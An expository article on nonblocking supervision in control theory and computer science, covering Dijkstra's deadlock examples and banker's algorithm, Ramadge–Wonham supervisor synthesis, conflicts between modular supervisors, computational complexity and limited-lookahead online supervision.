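# Supervising autonomous agents without preventing them from finishing

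## How a supervised agent gets stuck, and the first method to prevent it

In control theory and computer science, a supervisor is a mechanism that watches a system and can forbid some of its possible next actions. The system, generally called an agent (or a plant in control theory), may be a group of programs on one computer, a production line, a robot, or a language model that calls software tools. The supervisor enforces a specification, which describes the allowed behaviour, but it cannot make the agent act.

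A supervisor can enforce every rule in its specification and still leave the agent in a state where no permitted sequence of actions finishes the task. Nonblocking supervision ensures that, whatever the agent has done so far, it can still finish the task through permitted actions. Programmers encountered the problem in the 1960s, when several programs began to share one machine. The first well-known method for preventing it appears in Edsger Dijkstra's monograph on concurrent programs, *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965).

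### A child, a babysitter and a wet garden

In *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012) illustrate supervision with a babysitter (the supervisor) and a child (the agent). The babysitter can keep the child indoors, so going out is a controllable action, meaning the supervisor can forbid it. Getting muddy is an uncontrollable action because nobody can prevent it once the child is in the garden after rain.

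Suppose further that the child starts in the living room, that the afternoon ends when it sits down to dinner there, and that the babysitter's only rule is no mud indoors. Sitting at dinner is then the final state, in which the task counts as finished. A partial run is any sequence of actions the child can perform from the start, whether or not it finishes the task, such as "go out, get muddy". A complete run is one that ends in the final state, such as "go out, come in, sit down". A good run is a partial run that can be continued into a complete one.

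Suppose the babysitter checks each action only against the rule. She lets the child go out, because that brings no mud indoors. The child gets muddy. Coming in would now break the rule, so she refuses, and if the garden has no tap, she will keep refusing all evening. The child misses dinner even though nobody has broken a rule. Supervision is nonblocking only if every partial run that can occur under it is good (control theory states this in terms of formal languages). Under her supervision, "go out" was a good run, since the child might have come back clean, but "go out, get muddy" is not, so her supervision is not nonblocking.

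The remedy is to block a harmless action. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that a supervisor may have to stop the child from going outside because it cannot prevent what may happen afterwards, even though being in the garden is allowed. If dinner is in the living room, the child only misses some fresh air. But if dinner is at the neighbours' house and the only path leads through the garden, the supervisor must either risk the child arriving muddy or keep the child from eating. In a similar abstract example from the paper, an agent must start with a controllable action, which can be followed by either the desired action or a forbidden, uncontrollable one. The only supervisor that satisfies the specification blocks every action from the start.

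The muddy child is in a dead end, a state from which no permitted continuation reaches a final state, but it can still run round the garden until dark. In other dead ends, the agent has no permitted action and halts. Programmers usually call the halted condition deadlock and the endless, fruitless activity livelock. A supervisor that only ensures the agent always has a permitted action prevents deadlock but not livelock, which is also harder to notice from outside because the agent looks busy.

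### Why safety needs a second requirement

A babysitter who forbids everything she can forbid will never see mud indoors. A safety rule describes only what must not happen, and an agent that does nothing violates no such rule, so a designer who asks for safety alone has no ground for rejecting this babysitter. The ability to finish has to enter as a requirement of its own. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, write the two down separately for language-model agents that use tools, where the uncontrollable events include tool results and human decisions. Their supervisor is safe if no forbidden state is reachable under it, and nonblocking if from every reachable state some permitted sequence arrives at a terminal one. (Their agents may also answer a refusal by proposing again, a complication of its own.)

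Dijkstra had found the same gap in a much smaller setting. His 1965 monograph describes two programs that run in endless cycles. Each cycle contains a critical section, which the two must never carry out at the same time. In one of his trial solutions, each program has a flag that the other can read. A program raises its flag, waits while the other's flag is up, does its critical work and lowers its flag. The two can never be in their critical sections together, because a program enters only with its own flag up and after finding the other's down. Dijkstra verified that this solution was "completely safe" but rejected it because, if both programs raise their flags before either checks the other's, each waits for the other forever.

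In Dijkstra's next attempt, a program that finds the other's flag up lowers its own and starts again. This is just as safe and avoids the permanent halt. But two programs running in step can raise their flags, see each other's, lower their own, and repeat this forever. Dijkstra compared them to two people whose telephone call drops and who both redial at once, so each gets the engaged signal. People eventually get through because they seldom wait equally long before trying again. Identical machines might not, so he required that no choice of finite speeds for the two programs could postpone forever the decision about which goes first. The solution he accepted, by the mathematician Th. J. Dekker, adds a variable that records whose turn it is and decides which program goes first only when both flags are up.

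Unlike the child in the garden, the redialling programs can always still finish, because at every moment a small change in timing would let one of them through. Yet they may never finish. Nonblocking supervision in the plain sense permits this, so it can't guarantee completion. Ruling it out takes either a stronger requirement, such as Dijkstra's, or assumptions about how the agent behaves when it has the chance to finish.

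### The deadly embrace

Dijkstra's harder problem concerns a stock of interchangeable units that several programs borrow and return. In his example, the stock is 100 pages of storage, which programs request one at a time. Program P1 holds 40 pages and may need up to 80. P2 holds 20 and may need up to 60. Each may therefore need 40 more, and 40 are free, so either program could finish and then release all its pages. If each gets one more page, only 38 are free, while each may still need 39. If both then need their full amount before they return any pages, neither can continue unless somebody kills the other. Dijkstra called this the deadly embrace.

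Dijkstra ruled out killing programs halfway because that wastes the computing time already spent on them. An obvious precaution is to admit programs only while their maximum demands together fit in the store. This works, but he found it needlessly restrictive. P1 and P2, whose maximum demands total 140 pages, could never run together, although they occupy only 60 in the first situation. He wanted a rule that prevents the deadly embrace while refusing as little else as possible.

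### The banker's algorithm

The rule he gave is named after a banker who lends out a fixed capital in florins. Each customer states in advance the maximum he will need, and the banker accepts anyone whose maximum does not exceed the capital. Customers borrow and return one florin at a time. The banker may make a customer wait for any florin he requests, but must promise that it will come eventually.

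In supervision terms, the customers together are the agent and the banker is the supervisor. Paying out a florin is controllable, while requests and repayments are uncontrollable because the banker can't stop a customer from asking for more or make him repay early. In the final state, every customer has finished and the banker has all his capital back.

Before paying, the banker examines the situation that the payment would produce:

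1. For each customer he computes the remaining claim, which is the stated maximum minus the present loan. The cash is the capital minus all the loans.
2. He looks for a customer whose claim is no larger than the cash. That customer could borrow all he may still want and finish.
3. He counts this customer as finished and adds the customer's loan to the cash. (The customer would first draw his claim and then return claim and loan together, so the net gain is the loan.) He goes back to the second step with those who remain.
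4. If everyone finishes in this way, the situation is safe and he pays. If some customers remain and none of their claims fits within the cash, the situation is unsafe and the request has to wait.

A state is safe, then, if the customers have some order *p*₀, *p*₁, … in which each claim is covered by what is on hand when its turn comes:

claim(*pᵢ*) ≤ cash + loan(*p*₀) + … + loan(*pᵢ*₋₁).

In this example, the capital is 10 units and there are three borrowers. The right half of the table shows the position if C asks for one more unit and receives it.

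| Borrower | Maximum | Holds now | Remaining claim | Holds if C gets one more | Remaining claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Free units | | 2 | | 1 | |

Two units are now free, enough to cover only B's claim. When B finishes, it returns its 2 units, which brings the free total to 4, exactly what A may still need. When A finishes, the total rises to 8, which covers C's claim of 7. All three can finish in the order B, A, C, so the state is safe.

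If the banker lends C one more unit, only 1 will be free. B can still finish, which brings the free units to 3, but A may need 4 more and C may need 6. No other order of completion helps. The banker therefore makes C wait, although he has 2 units free and C is well within its stated maximum. He could safely lend the same unit to A if A asked for it. A would then hold 5 units, with 1 free. Once B finished, there would again be 3 free units, enough to cover A's remaining claim of 3, and C could finish after A.

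In a later note, *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm* (1982), Dijkstra proved that if the banker fails once to find an order in which every customer can finish, no such order exists, so he can refuse without trying others. A failed attempt leaves a group of customers who may each claim more than the banker's cash plus everything the finished customers return. If everyone in this group borrows up to their maximum before returning anything, the banker cannot help any of them finish, whatever order he served the others in. The order doesn't matter because a customer who finishes only adds to the available cash, so serving one whose needs can be met never hurts another's chances. In their survey *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani gave the search time as proportional to the square of the number of running tasks.

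### An unsafe state is not yet a deadlock

In the state that the banker refused to enter, nobody is stuck. One unit is free, B can finish, and A may turn out to need only 3 more units instead of 4. If so, A can also finish and return 7 units, leaving more than enough for C. Deadlock occurs only if A and C both ask for more than is available before either returns a unit. Many borrowers never reach their maximum. Dijkstra's later note gives a smaller example, with a capital of 4 units, all lent to two processes that hold 2 each and may each need 3. They deadlock only if both ask for a third unit before either returns any.

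With luck, the borrowers can still finish from an unsafe state, but whether they do depends on their requests and repayments, which the banker cannot control. If those go badly, no refusal by the banker can keep the borrowers from getting stuck. The algorithm therefore keeps them out of every unsafe state.

How often such caution is unnecessary depends on what the supervisor knows. Coffman and colleagues compare two models. In the first, the system knows each task's steps and the resources each step needs, so an unsafe state means that deadlock is unavoidable. The second model, due to A. N. Habermann, extends the banker's setting to several kinds of resource and uses only the maximum claims. It needs far less information and a quicker search, but it produces what the survey calls "false threats of deadlocks", in which the system refuses some requests that would have done no harm, while resources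 lie idle.

### What the banker takes on trust

The stated maximum has to be true. If A in the example said 8 units but really needs 9, the 4 units free after B finishes are not enough for A to finish, and the order B, A, C no longer works. Each customer's transaction must also take a finite time. Within a finite period of receiving a florin he asked for, a customer must ask for another, return one, or finish and repay everything. If B takes its third unit and never repays, only 1 unit is left for A, who may want 4, and C, who may want 7.

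Because these assumptions exclude the redialling kind of delay, the algorithm ensures that the borrowers will finish, not just that they can. Postponing a request leaves the loans unchanged, so the state remains safe, and Dijkstra concludes that the request will be granted within a finite time.

Designers of operating systems had other ways to deal with deadlock. In their survey, Coffman and colleagues list four conditions that must all hold before a deadlock can occur: tasks need exclusive use of resources, they keep what they have while they wait for more, nobody can take a resource away by force, and a circle of tasks forms in which each holds something the next one needs. A system that permanently rules out one of these conditions does not need the banker's algorithm. It can make every task request all its resources at once, for example, or make all tasks acquire them in one fixed order.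 Requesting everything at once leaves equipment unused for long periods. IBM used a fixed order in part of its OS/360 system. Coffman and colleagues preferred such prevention where the constraints were tolerable, and noted that nobody yet had good measurements of the search algorithms' overhead or how well they used a machine. Dijkstra added to his later note that it did not signal renewed interest in the banker's algorithm as a scheduling strategy.

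Another reason the banker's test takes little computation is that every completed loan leaves the bank with more cash available than before. In the full-information model, by contrast, a step of a task may keep resources it has newly acquired, so an early choice can spoil a later one, and the search for a workable order may have to backtrack.

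## Supervisory control theory defines nonblocking supervision

Few agents are like the banker's customers, who only ever add to the cash when they finish. A broken machine holds up the machines that wait for its parts, and a vehicle that enters a narrow lane can trap another. In the 1980s the control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervision for any agent that can be described by the sequences of actions it could perform. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest part of the allowed behaviour that a supervisor can enforce. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, set out the wider theory.

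Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that the proposal met with indifference and some hostility. Computer scientists found its use of finite automata trivial, and control engineers found it irrelevant. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to consider the paper accepted it.

### Runs as strings, agents as languages

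The theory takes its vocabulary from formal language theory. Actions, which control theorists call events, are the letters of an alphabet Σ. A sequence of actions is a string, and a set of strings is a language. A prefix of a string is any initial part of it, including the empty string and the whole string. For a language *K*, pre(*K*) is the set of all prefixes of strings in *K*.

Two languages describe an agent: the generated language *L*, which contains every run, partial or complete, and the marked language *L*ₘ, which contains only the complete runs. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a machine that can be idle, working or down. "Start" takes it from idle to working, "finish" takes it from working to idle, "break" takes it from working to down, and "repair" takes it from down to idle. Idle is both its initial state and its only final state. "Start, break" is therefore in *L* but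 not in *L*ₘ, while "start, finish" and "start, break, repair" are in both. The empty string is also in both, because the machine starts in its final state.

An agent can keep acting after it reaches a final state. The machine can return to idle thousands of times, and each time it has finished all the work it started.

An agent is nonblocking if

pre(*L*ₘ) = *L*.

Every prefix of a complete run is a partial run, so pre(*L*ₘ) contains nothing outside *L*. The equation adds the converse, that every partial run is a prefix of a complete run. For an agent with finitely many states, this means that every reachable state has a path to a final state. The condition therefore excludes both deadlock and livelock.

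### What a supervisor can change

A supervisor is a function *f* that takes the run so far and returns the set of actions it permits next. This set must include every uncontrollable action. The uncontrollable actions form a subset Σᵤ of the alphabet. The general theory sets no limit on the supervisor's memory, so *f* may depend on the whole history.

The runs that can occur under supervision form a language *L*_f, which is a subset of *L* and is built up one action at a time. The empty run can always occur. If a run *w* can occur, then *w* followed by an action σ can also occur, provided the agent can perform σ after *w* and *f*(*w*) permits it. When the supervisor permits several actions, the agent may take any of them, and the theory makes no assumption about which.

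The complete runs under supervision are the members of *L*_f that also belong to *L*ₘ. The supervisor has no say over which states are final; it can only keep the agent from reaching some of them. Supervision is nonblocking if

pre(*L*_f ∩ *L*ₘ) = *L*_f.

An agent that is nonblocking on its own can become blocking under supervision, like the muddy child whom the babysitter kept out of the house.

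### When a nonblocking supervisor exists

Suppose a designer has chosen a nonempty set *K* of complete runs and wants a supervisor under which exactly these runs can be completed and the agent never gets stuck. By Ramadge and Wonham's theorem, which Girault, Loiseau and Roux (2016), in *On-line compositional controller synthesis for AGV*, restate in compact form, such a supervisor exists if and only if *K* meets two conditions:

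pre(*K*)Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ pre(*K*)  (controllability)

pre(*K*) ∩ *L*ₘ = *K*  (closure relative to *L*ₘ)

The left side of the controllability condition contains every string formed by taking a prefix of a run in *K* and adding one uncontrollable action that the agent could perform next. Each of these strings must also be a prefix of a run in *K*, so no uncontrollable action may take the agent out of the desired behaviour. For example, if a babysitter wants only afternoons in which the child goes out and comes back clean, *K* is uncontrollable. "Go out" is a prefix of such an afternoon, and getting muddy is an uncontrollable action that can follow it, but no afternoon in *K* begins with "go out, get muddy".

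Closure relative to *L*ₘ concerns runs that finish earlier than the designer wants. Suppose the machine's owner wants it to complete an even number of work cycles, so *K* contains only the empty run and the runs with two cycles, four cycles and so on. Every partial run of the machine can be extended to one of these, so pre(*K*) is the whole of *L* and controllability holds trivially. But the machine is idle after one cycle, and idle is a final state, so a supervisor that allows two cycles can't prevent the first from counting as a finished task. To require pairs, the owner has to change the model so that idle after an odd number of cycles is a different, unfinished state.

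The proof also constructs the supervisor. After any run *w* in pre(*K*), it permits all uncontrollable actions and those controllable actions σ for which *w*σ is in pre(*K*). Controllability ensures that the uncontrollable actions do not lead outside pre(*K*), so exactly the strings in pre(*K*) can occur. By the closure condition, the complete runs among them are exactly those in *K*. Every string that can occur is then a prefix of a complete run, so the supervisor is nonblocking.

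Conversely, if some nonblocking supervisor achieves *K*, the runs that can occur under it are exactly those in pre(*K*). If an uncontrollable action can follow one of these runs, no supervisor can prevent it, so the run extended by that action must also be in pre(*K*). If a run in pre(*K*) is complete, it is a complete run under supervision and so belongs to *K*.

### Why there is a largest solution

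A designer usually starts with a specification of all acceptable behaviour. This specification often fails the controllability condition, so the supervisor has to allow less. To rule out supervisors that forbid everything they can, Wonham and colleagues required the supervisor to allow as much of the specified behaviour as possible. This requirement makes sense only if one solution allows more than all the others. Such a solution might not exist, because two supervisors could each allow something the other forbids, with no way of combining them.

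The union of two controllable languages, *K*₁ and *K*₂, is also controllable. Any prefix *w* of a string in the union is a prefix of a string in at least one of them, say *K*₁. If an uncontrollable action can follow *w*, the longer string is in pre(*K*₁), because *K*₁ is controllable, and so it is also a prefix of a string in the union. The union also preserves closure relative to *L*ₘ. A complete run that is a prefix of a string in the union is a prefix of a string in *K*₁ or *K*₂, so it belongs to that language and therefore to the union.

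The argument works for any number of languages, even infinitely many. The union of all the controllable languages inside a specification *K* is therefore the largest controllable sublanguage of *K*, written *K*↑. For example, if one acceptable supervisor lets a robot use the left corridor and another lets it use the right, some acceptable supervisor allows both. The supervisor that achieves *K*↑ is maximally permissive, since it forbids no action that another acceptable supervisor would allow at the same point.

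*K*↑ may be empty, and then no supervisor satisfies the specification without risking a dead end. A designer may also have a list of runs that the agent must remain free to perform, such as a workshop's ordinary jobs, and a wider set of runs that it must never leave. Ramadge and Wonham show that a supervisor can keep the behaviour between these two bounds if and only if the largest controllable sublanguage of the wider set contains every run on the list.

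This setting has a unique best supervisor, but one may not exist when messages between agent and supervisor take time, when several events can happen at the same instant, or when the supervisor does not see all the agent's actions.

### Removing states until nothing changes

When the agent and the specification both have finitely many states, an algorithm can compute *K*↑. It first combines the two into a single automaton, in which each state pairs a state of the agent with a state of the specification. The pairing is necessary because a rule may depend on past events that the agent's state does not record. For example, a rule may require machines to be repaired in the order they broke down. If two machines are down, their states do not show which one failed first, but the specification's state does.

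The algorithm then deletes the forbidden states and alternates two removals:

1. Remove every state from which no final state can be reached through the states that remain.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable action leads to a state already removed.

The procedure stops when neither step removes any more states. If the initial state has been removed, no suitable supervisor exists. Otherwise, the supervisor tracks the agent through the remaining states and forbids each controllable action that would lead to a removed one.

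A small example shows both removals at work. The agent begins in *start*, and *goal* is the only final state.

| From | Action | Can the supervisor forbid it? | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | yes | goal |
| start | b | yes | middle |
| middle | c | yes | goal |
| middle | u | no | trap |
| trap | d | yes | forbidden |

Once the forbidden state is gone, nothing leads out of *trap*, so it cannot reach *goal* and the first removal deletes it. *Middle* can still reach *goal* through action c, but the second removal deletes it because the uncontrollable action u leads from *middle* into *trap*. *Start* can still reach *goal* through action a, and no uncontrollable action leaves it, so the algorithm stops. The resulting supervisor permits a and forbids b.

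*Middle* breaks no rule, and an agent that reaches it may well continue to *goal*. But *middle* must be removed because the supervisor cannot stop an agent there from entering *trap*. The banker's algorithm avoids unsafe states for the same reason. If action a did not exist, removing *middle* would leave *start* without a path to *goal*. *Start* would then be removed too, and the designer would learn that no nonblocking supervisor exists.

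In terms of languages, the acceptable complete runs are "a" and "b, c". The string "b" is a prefix of "b, c", but "b, u" is a prefix of neither run, so the set is not controllable. Its largest controllable subset contains only "a".

A designer who cares only about safety would use the second removal alone, starting from the forbidden state. The only action that leads there is d, which is controllable, so no other state is removed and the supervisor forbids only d. The agent may then choose b. If u follows, the agent reaches *trap*, where the supervisor forbids the only available action. The agent avoids the forbidden state but never finishes the task. If d were uncontrollable, the designer's rule would already exclude *trap* and *middle* for safety. The two supervisors differ in this example only because the safety supervisor can wait to intervene until the agent is one action from the forbidden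 state and can no longer finish.

The algorithm removes no state unnecessarily. The first kind of removal deletes states from which an agent cannot finish without passing through a state already removed. The second deletes states from which an uncontrollable action can take the agent into a removed state. By induction over the removals, every safe and nonblocking supervisor must keep the agent out of all the deleted states. When the algorithm stops, each remaining state has a path to a final state, and no uncontrollable action leads out of the remaining set, so a supervisor that permits every action within that set is safe and nonblocking.

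### Two animals in a maze

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse that move through five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Each door lets only the cat or only the mouse through, and in only one direction, except that the cat can go both ways through the door between rooms 1 and 3. The supervisor can close every door except that one. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. The supervisor must keep them from ever being in the same room and ensure that both can always return to their starting rooms.

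Suppose that, from the starting position, the cat moves to room 0 and the mouse to room 3. They are in different rooms, so they have broken no rule. The mouse's only way out leads to room 0, where the cat is. The cat can go to room 3, where the mouse is, or to room 1. From room 1, the cat could go on to room 2, and the mouse could then return through room 0 to room 4. The first removal keeps this position because a way home exists.

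But room 1 has the door that nobody can close, and it leads to room 3. With the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, the supervisor cannot prevent a meeting, so the second removal deletes that position. The cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3 now have no permitted move, so the first removal deletes their position when it runs again. The algorithm has to alternate because each kind of removal can expose states for the other to delete. A supervisor for safety alone would let the cat enter room 0 and the mouse enter room 3, then keep shut every door they could leave by.

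The full computation produces a simple supervisor. While both animals are at home, either may leave. If the cat leaves room 2, the supervisor confines the mouse to room 4 and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves room 4, the supervisor confines the cat to room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4, from which it can return.

### Two good supervisors can block each other

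A supervisor for a whole system quickly becomes unwieldy. In another of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines in a small factory feed parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The buffer must not overflow, or be empty when the third machine needs a part, and two more rules govern the order of repairs. The combined specification has 32 states, and its maximally permissive supervisor has 96 states and 302 transitions.

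In this factory, four small supervisors working together have exactly the same effect as the large one. An action can happen only if all four permit it. The first subtracts the number of feeding machines at work from the number of empty places in the buffer, and prevents either machine from starting when the result is zero. The second prevents the third machine from taking a part when the buffer is empty. The other two enforce the order of repairs.

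This does not always work. Suppose two programs, P and Q, each need a printer and a scanner at the same time. P takes the printer first, and Q takes the scanner first. Each releases both devices when it is done, and the task is finished when both programs are. Each device has its own supervisor, and nothing else stops a program from taking a device that is already in use.

The printer's supervisor is nonblocking by itself. Suppose P has taken the printer and Q the scanner. This supervisor does not restrict the scanner, so P can take that as well, finish, and release the printer for Q. The scanner's supervisor is also nonblocking by itself, because it lets Q take the printer, finish, and release the scanner for P. But when both supervisors are active and each program has taken its first device, the scanner's supervisor prevents P from taking the scanner, and the printer's supervisor prevents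 Q from taking the printer. Neither program can finish, a deadlock that Dijkstra called the deadly embrace.

Let *K*₁ be the complete runs that the printer's supervisor allows and *K*₂ those that the scanner's supervisor allows. The string "P takes the printer, Q takes the scanner" is a prefix of a run in *K*₁, in which P goes on to take the scanner while Q still has it. It is also a prefix of a run in *K*₂, in which Q goes on to take the printer while P still has it. No run that continues this string belongs to both languages. Ramadge and Wonham call two languages nonconflicting if this never happens:

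pre(*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂) = pre(*K*₁) ∩ pre(*K*₂).

Two languages are nonconflicting if, whenever they share a prefix, they also share a complete run that begins with it. Combining two nonblocking supervisors gives a nonblocking supervisor exactly when the languages of complete runs they allow are nonconflicting. When synthesizing a supervisor for two specifications, a designer can compute the largest controllable sublanguage for each one separately. If the results are nonconflicting, the runs they have in common form the largest controllable sublanguage for both specifications together.

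Any two languages that contain all their own prefixes are nonconflicting. Pure safety rules have this form, because if a run has broken no rule, none of its prefixes has either. Designers can therefore combine safety supervisors without undermining what either achieves. Separately designed supervisors can interfere with each other only when the system is also required to finish.

P and Q need further coordination, such as a rule that neither may take its first device while the other holds one. In general, a designer has to examine the joint behaviour of all the components to find such a rule. Wonham and colleagues write that a designer can divide authority over individual components among local supervisors, but guaranteeing that these supervisors will not block one another means solving the nonblocking problem for the whole system, which takes exponential effort.

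### What synthesis costs

For a single agent with *m* states and a specification with *n* states, the combined automaton has at most *mn* states. Each round of removals except the last deletes at least one state, so there are at most about *mn* rounds. Each round takes time proportional to *mn* for a fixed alphabet. Ramadge and Wonham bound the whole computation at the order of *m*²*n*². Checking whether a given language is already controllable takes only one pass over the combined states. In *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, Tsitsiklis (1987) found that the problem under full observation is easy to solve by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the outcomes.

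Finding a supervisor with the fewest states is much harder, and Tsitsiklis showed that it is intractable. Ramadge and Wonham report that even deciding whether a given supervisor can be reduced to at most a given number of states is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the input size. Ramadge and Wonham did not consider this a serious loss, because they thought a supervisor with a clear structure was often more useful than the smallest one.

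The number of states causes more trouble. A plant usually consists of several components, and each combination of their states is a state of the plant. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, ten machines with five states each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. An algorithm whose running time grows with the square of that number is polynomial but of little practical use. Each further specification multiplies the number of combinations again.

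A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. In *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, Gohari and Wonham (2000) found that a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist when the agent is built from *m* components that run concurrently, or when *n* separate specifications define its allowed behaviour. In general, one cannot avoid building a state space whose size is exponential in *m* + *n*.

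Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems*, showed that when a system is given as separate modules, deciding whether any supervisor can achieve a global specification is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, and computer scientists expect them to need more than polynomial time. Many problems of checking a given supervisor for such a system are equally hard, even for prefix-closed languages, where conflict can't arise. Combining modules therefore takes a lot of computation even without checking whether the agent can finish.

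These results concern the worst case, and some systems have a structure that makes a supervisor easier to compute. Ramadge and Wonham describe a problem in which at most *k* of *p* components may be in certain states at once, such as using a shared tool, while each component must keep its full range of behaviour. If the components are otherwise independent, a designer can analyse them one at a time and build a maximally permissive supervisor in polynomial time. But if the components share even one event, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem in general, although reasonable restrictions on shared events can make one possible.

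Engineers meet both difficulties in practice. Su, van Schuppen and Rooda call blocking one of the major obstacles to synthesis for industrial-size systems. Girault and colleagues encountered it with automated guided vehicles, which carry goods between workstations along narrow lanes. Their supervisor can control whether a vehicle enters a section of lane, but not when it reaches the other end. If two vehicles enter from opposite ends, they may be unable to continue without colliding. On an industrial site, such a blockage can stop production for ten to twenty minutes. The usual precaution is to admit only one vehicle to the critical area at a time, which prevents blocking but limits how much the vehicles can transport overall.

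The maximally permissive supervisor would admit more vehicles, but the number of joint positions grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. In one earlier approach that Girault and colleagues discuss, synthesis became impossible with four or more vehicles. They instead compute a supervisor for part of the fleet and add one vehicle at a time to the result. States already removed never have to be considered again, because an additional vehicle cannot free others that are blocking each other. The final supervisor is the same as the one obtained from the full product, but takes less time and memory to compute. In their tests, the method is fast enough to recalculate the supervisor while the fleet is running, each time a vehicle receives a new mission.

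## Deciding online with limited lookahead

Girault and colleagues recalculate their supervisor whenever a vehicle receives a new mission, but each calculation covers everything the fleet could do. Other systems change too often for this or have no complete model. In *Limited lookahead policies in supervisory control of discrete event systems*, Chung, Lafortune and Lin (1992) proposed that a supervisor compute only its next decision, based on what the agent could do in the next *N* steps, and repeat the calculation after every action.

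### Why the supervisor decides during execution

*Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) illustrates the method with a small airfield. Aircraft circle the field clockwise through sections of airspace, arriving at any of four corners and leaving at two of them. The supervisor controls every movement, but not the notices that an aircraft is about to arrive or wants to take off. No two aircraft may occupy the same section, and an arriving aircraft can wait for at most one controllable action.

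Even this simplified airspace has about 600,000 states with five aircraft in the air. Each arrival adds a component to the model and each departure removes one, so a supervisor computed offline would soon be out of date.

In other cases the model is unknown at the start. *Extension based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems*, by Kumar, Cheung and Marcus, gives the example of a database that interleaves the operations of several transactions. Nobody knows in advance which transactions will arrive. The specification may also be incomplete if part of it depends on sensor readings during execution.

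### From the tree to the decision

After each action, the supervisor of Chung and colleagues goes through five steps:

1. It expands a tree of all the sequences of up to *N* actions that the agent could perform next.
2. It cuts off every branch that leaves the specification.
3. It decides how to treat the undecided branches, which reach the edge of the window without leaving the specification.
4. It computes the largest controllable sublanguage of the resulting tree, as an offline supervisor does for the whole model.
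5. It permits the first action of every remaining branch, together with all uncontrollable actions.

The window then moves forward by one step and the calculation starts again.

The third step allows two attitudes. A conservative supervisor treats every undecided branch as a failure, and an optimistic supervisor treats it as a complete run. If *K*/*w* is the set of continuations that turn the run so far, *w*, into a member of *K*, the supervisor works with these sets:

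conservative: the members of *K*/*w* with at most *N* − 1 actions

optimistic: the members of *K*/*w* with at most *N* actions, and all undecided branches

A branch that finishes the task exactly at the edge is also undecided, because an uncontrollable action might follow it.

If nothing remains after the fourth step, the supervisor has no safe decision. Chung and colleagues call this a run-time error, or a starting error if it happens before the agent has acted.

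### A boat at the entrance to a canal

Suppose a boat can either moor at a quay outside a canal or pass through three gates and moor in the harbour at the far end. The boat can't turn round in the canal. The lock-keeper controls the gates and looks three steps ahead. Mooring in the harbour is the fourth step, so she can't see it from the entrance.

Suppose first that the tide may strand the boat after the third gate, before it has moored, and that the specification forbids this. An optimistic keeper sees a branch that passes through three gates without breaking a rule, treats it as a complete run, and opens the first gate. Once the boat is through, her window includes the tide. She cannot stop the tide, so she keeps the second gate shut, and the boat is in a dead end. A conservative keeper would have kept the first gate shut and left the boat to moor at the outside quay, as the maximally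 permissive supervisor would.

Now suppose there is no tide. The conservative keeper still refuses to open the first gate, because she cannot see the boat reach its mooring, so she keeps the boat out of the harbour needlessly. If there were no outside quay, she would have a starting error and the boat could not finish, even though nothing stands in its way. The optimistic keeper makes the right decision here.

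Longer windows correct both mistakes. With a four-step window, the optimistic keeper sees the tide before she opens the first gate. The conservative keeper needs a five-step window to admit the boat when there is no tide, because the mooring is exactly at the edge of a four-step window.

### What each attitude guarantees

An optimistic supervisor allows every run that the maximally permissive supervisor allows, and possibly others that lead to a dead end or to forbidden behaviour. A longer window can only make it stricter. If a suitable supervisor exists, a conservative supervisor allows only runs that the maximally permissive one allows, though possibly not all of them, and a longer window can only make it more permissive. Chung and colleagues also proved that no conservative supervisor allows more than an optimistic one, whatever their window lengths.

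Another advantage of the conservative attitude is that if there is no starting error, there will never be a run-time error. The supervisor permits an action only after finding a way to finish afterwards that no uncontrollable action can invalidate. After the action, that solution still fits inside the window, with at least one step left over. A single check at the start therefore ensures that the agent can always finish in fewer than *N* further steps, although, as with nonblocking supervision in general, it doesn't ensure that the agent will finish.

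### How long the window must be

For some agents, a long enough window gives exactly the decisions of the maximally permissive supervisor. The required length depends on the specification.

When safety is the only requirement, the agent may stop anywhere, and the supervisor only has to know whether uncontrollable actions can make the agent violate the specification. Let *N*ᵤ be the length of the longest unbroken sequence of uncontrollable actions. An optimistic supervisor then needs a window of *N*ᵤ + 1 steps, enough for one controllable action and the uncontrollable sequence that may follow. A conservative supervisor without a starting error needs *N*ᵤ + 2 steps, because it must also see that the sequence has ended. At the airfield, at most two notices can arrive in a row, so if safety were the only requirement, three steps would be enough for the optimistic supervisor and four for the conservative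 one.

If the agent must also be able to finish, the supervisor has to look as far as the points where the outcome becomes clear. There are two kinds:

- A resting point is an acceptable complete run after which only controllable actions can follow, so the supervisor could hold the agent there.
- A crossing point is a partial run within the specification after which an uncontrollable action can leave it.

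If some suitable supervisor exists, the optimistic attitude gives the maximally permissive decisions when

*N* is at least one more than the length of the longest stretch from the start or a resting point to a crossing point, with no resting or crossing point in between.

For the conservative attitude, every acceptable complete run must be a resting point and there must be no starting error. The condition is then

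*N* ≥ 1 + the longest stretch from the start or a resting point to the next resting point.

In the canal with a tide, the crossing point comes after three gates, which gives the optimistic keeper's four steps. Without a tide, the harbour mooring is a resting point four steps from the start, which gives the conservative keeper's five.

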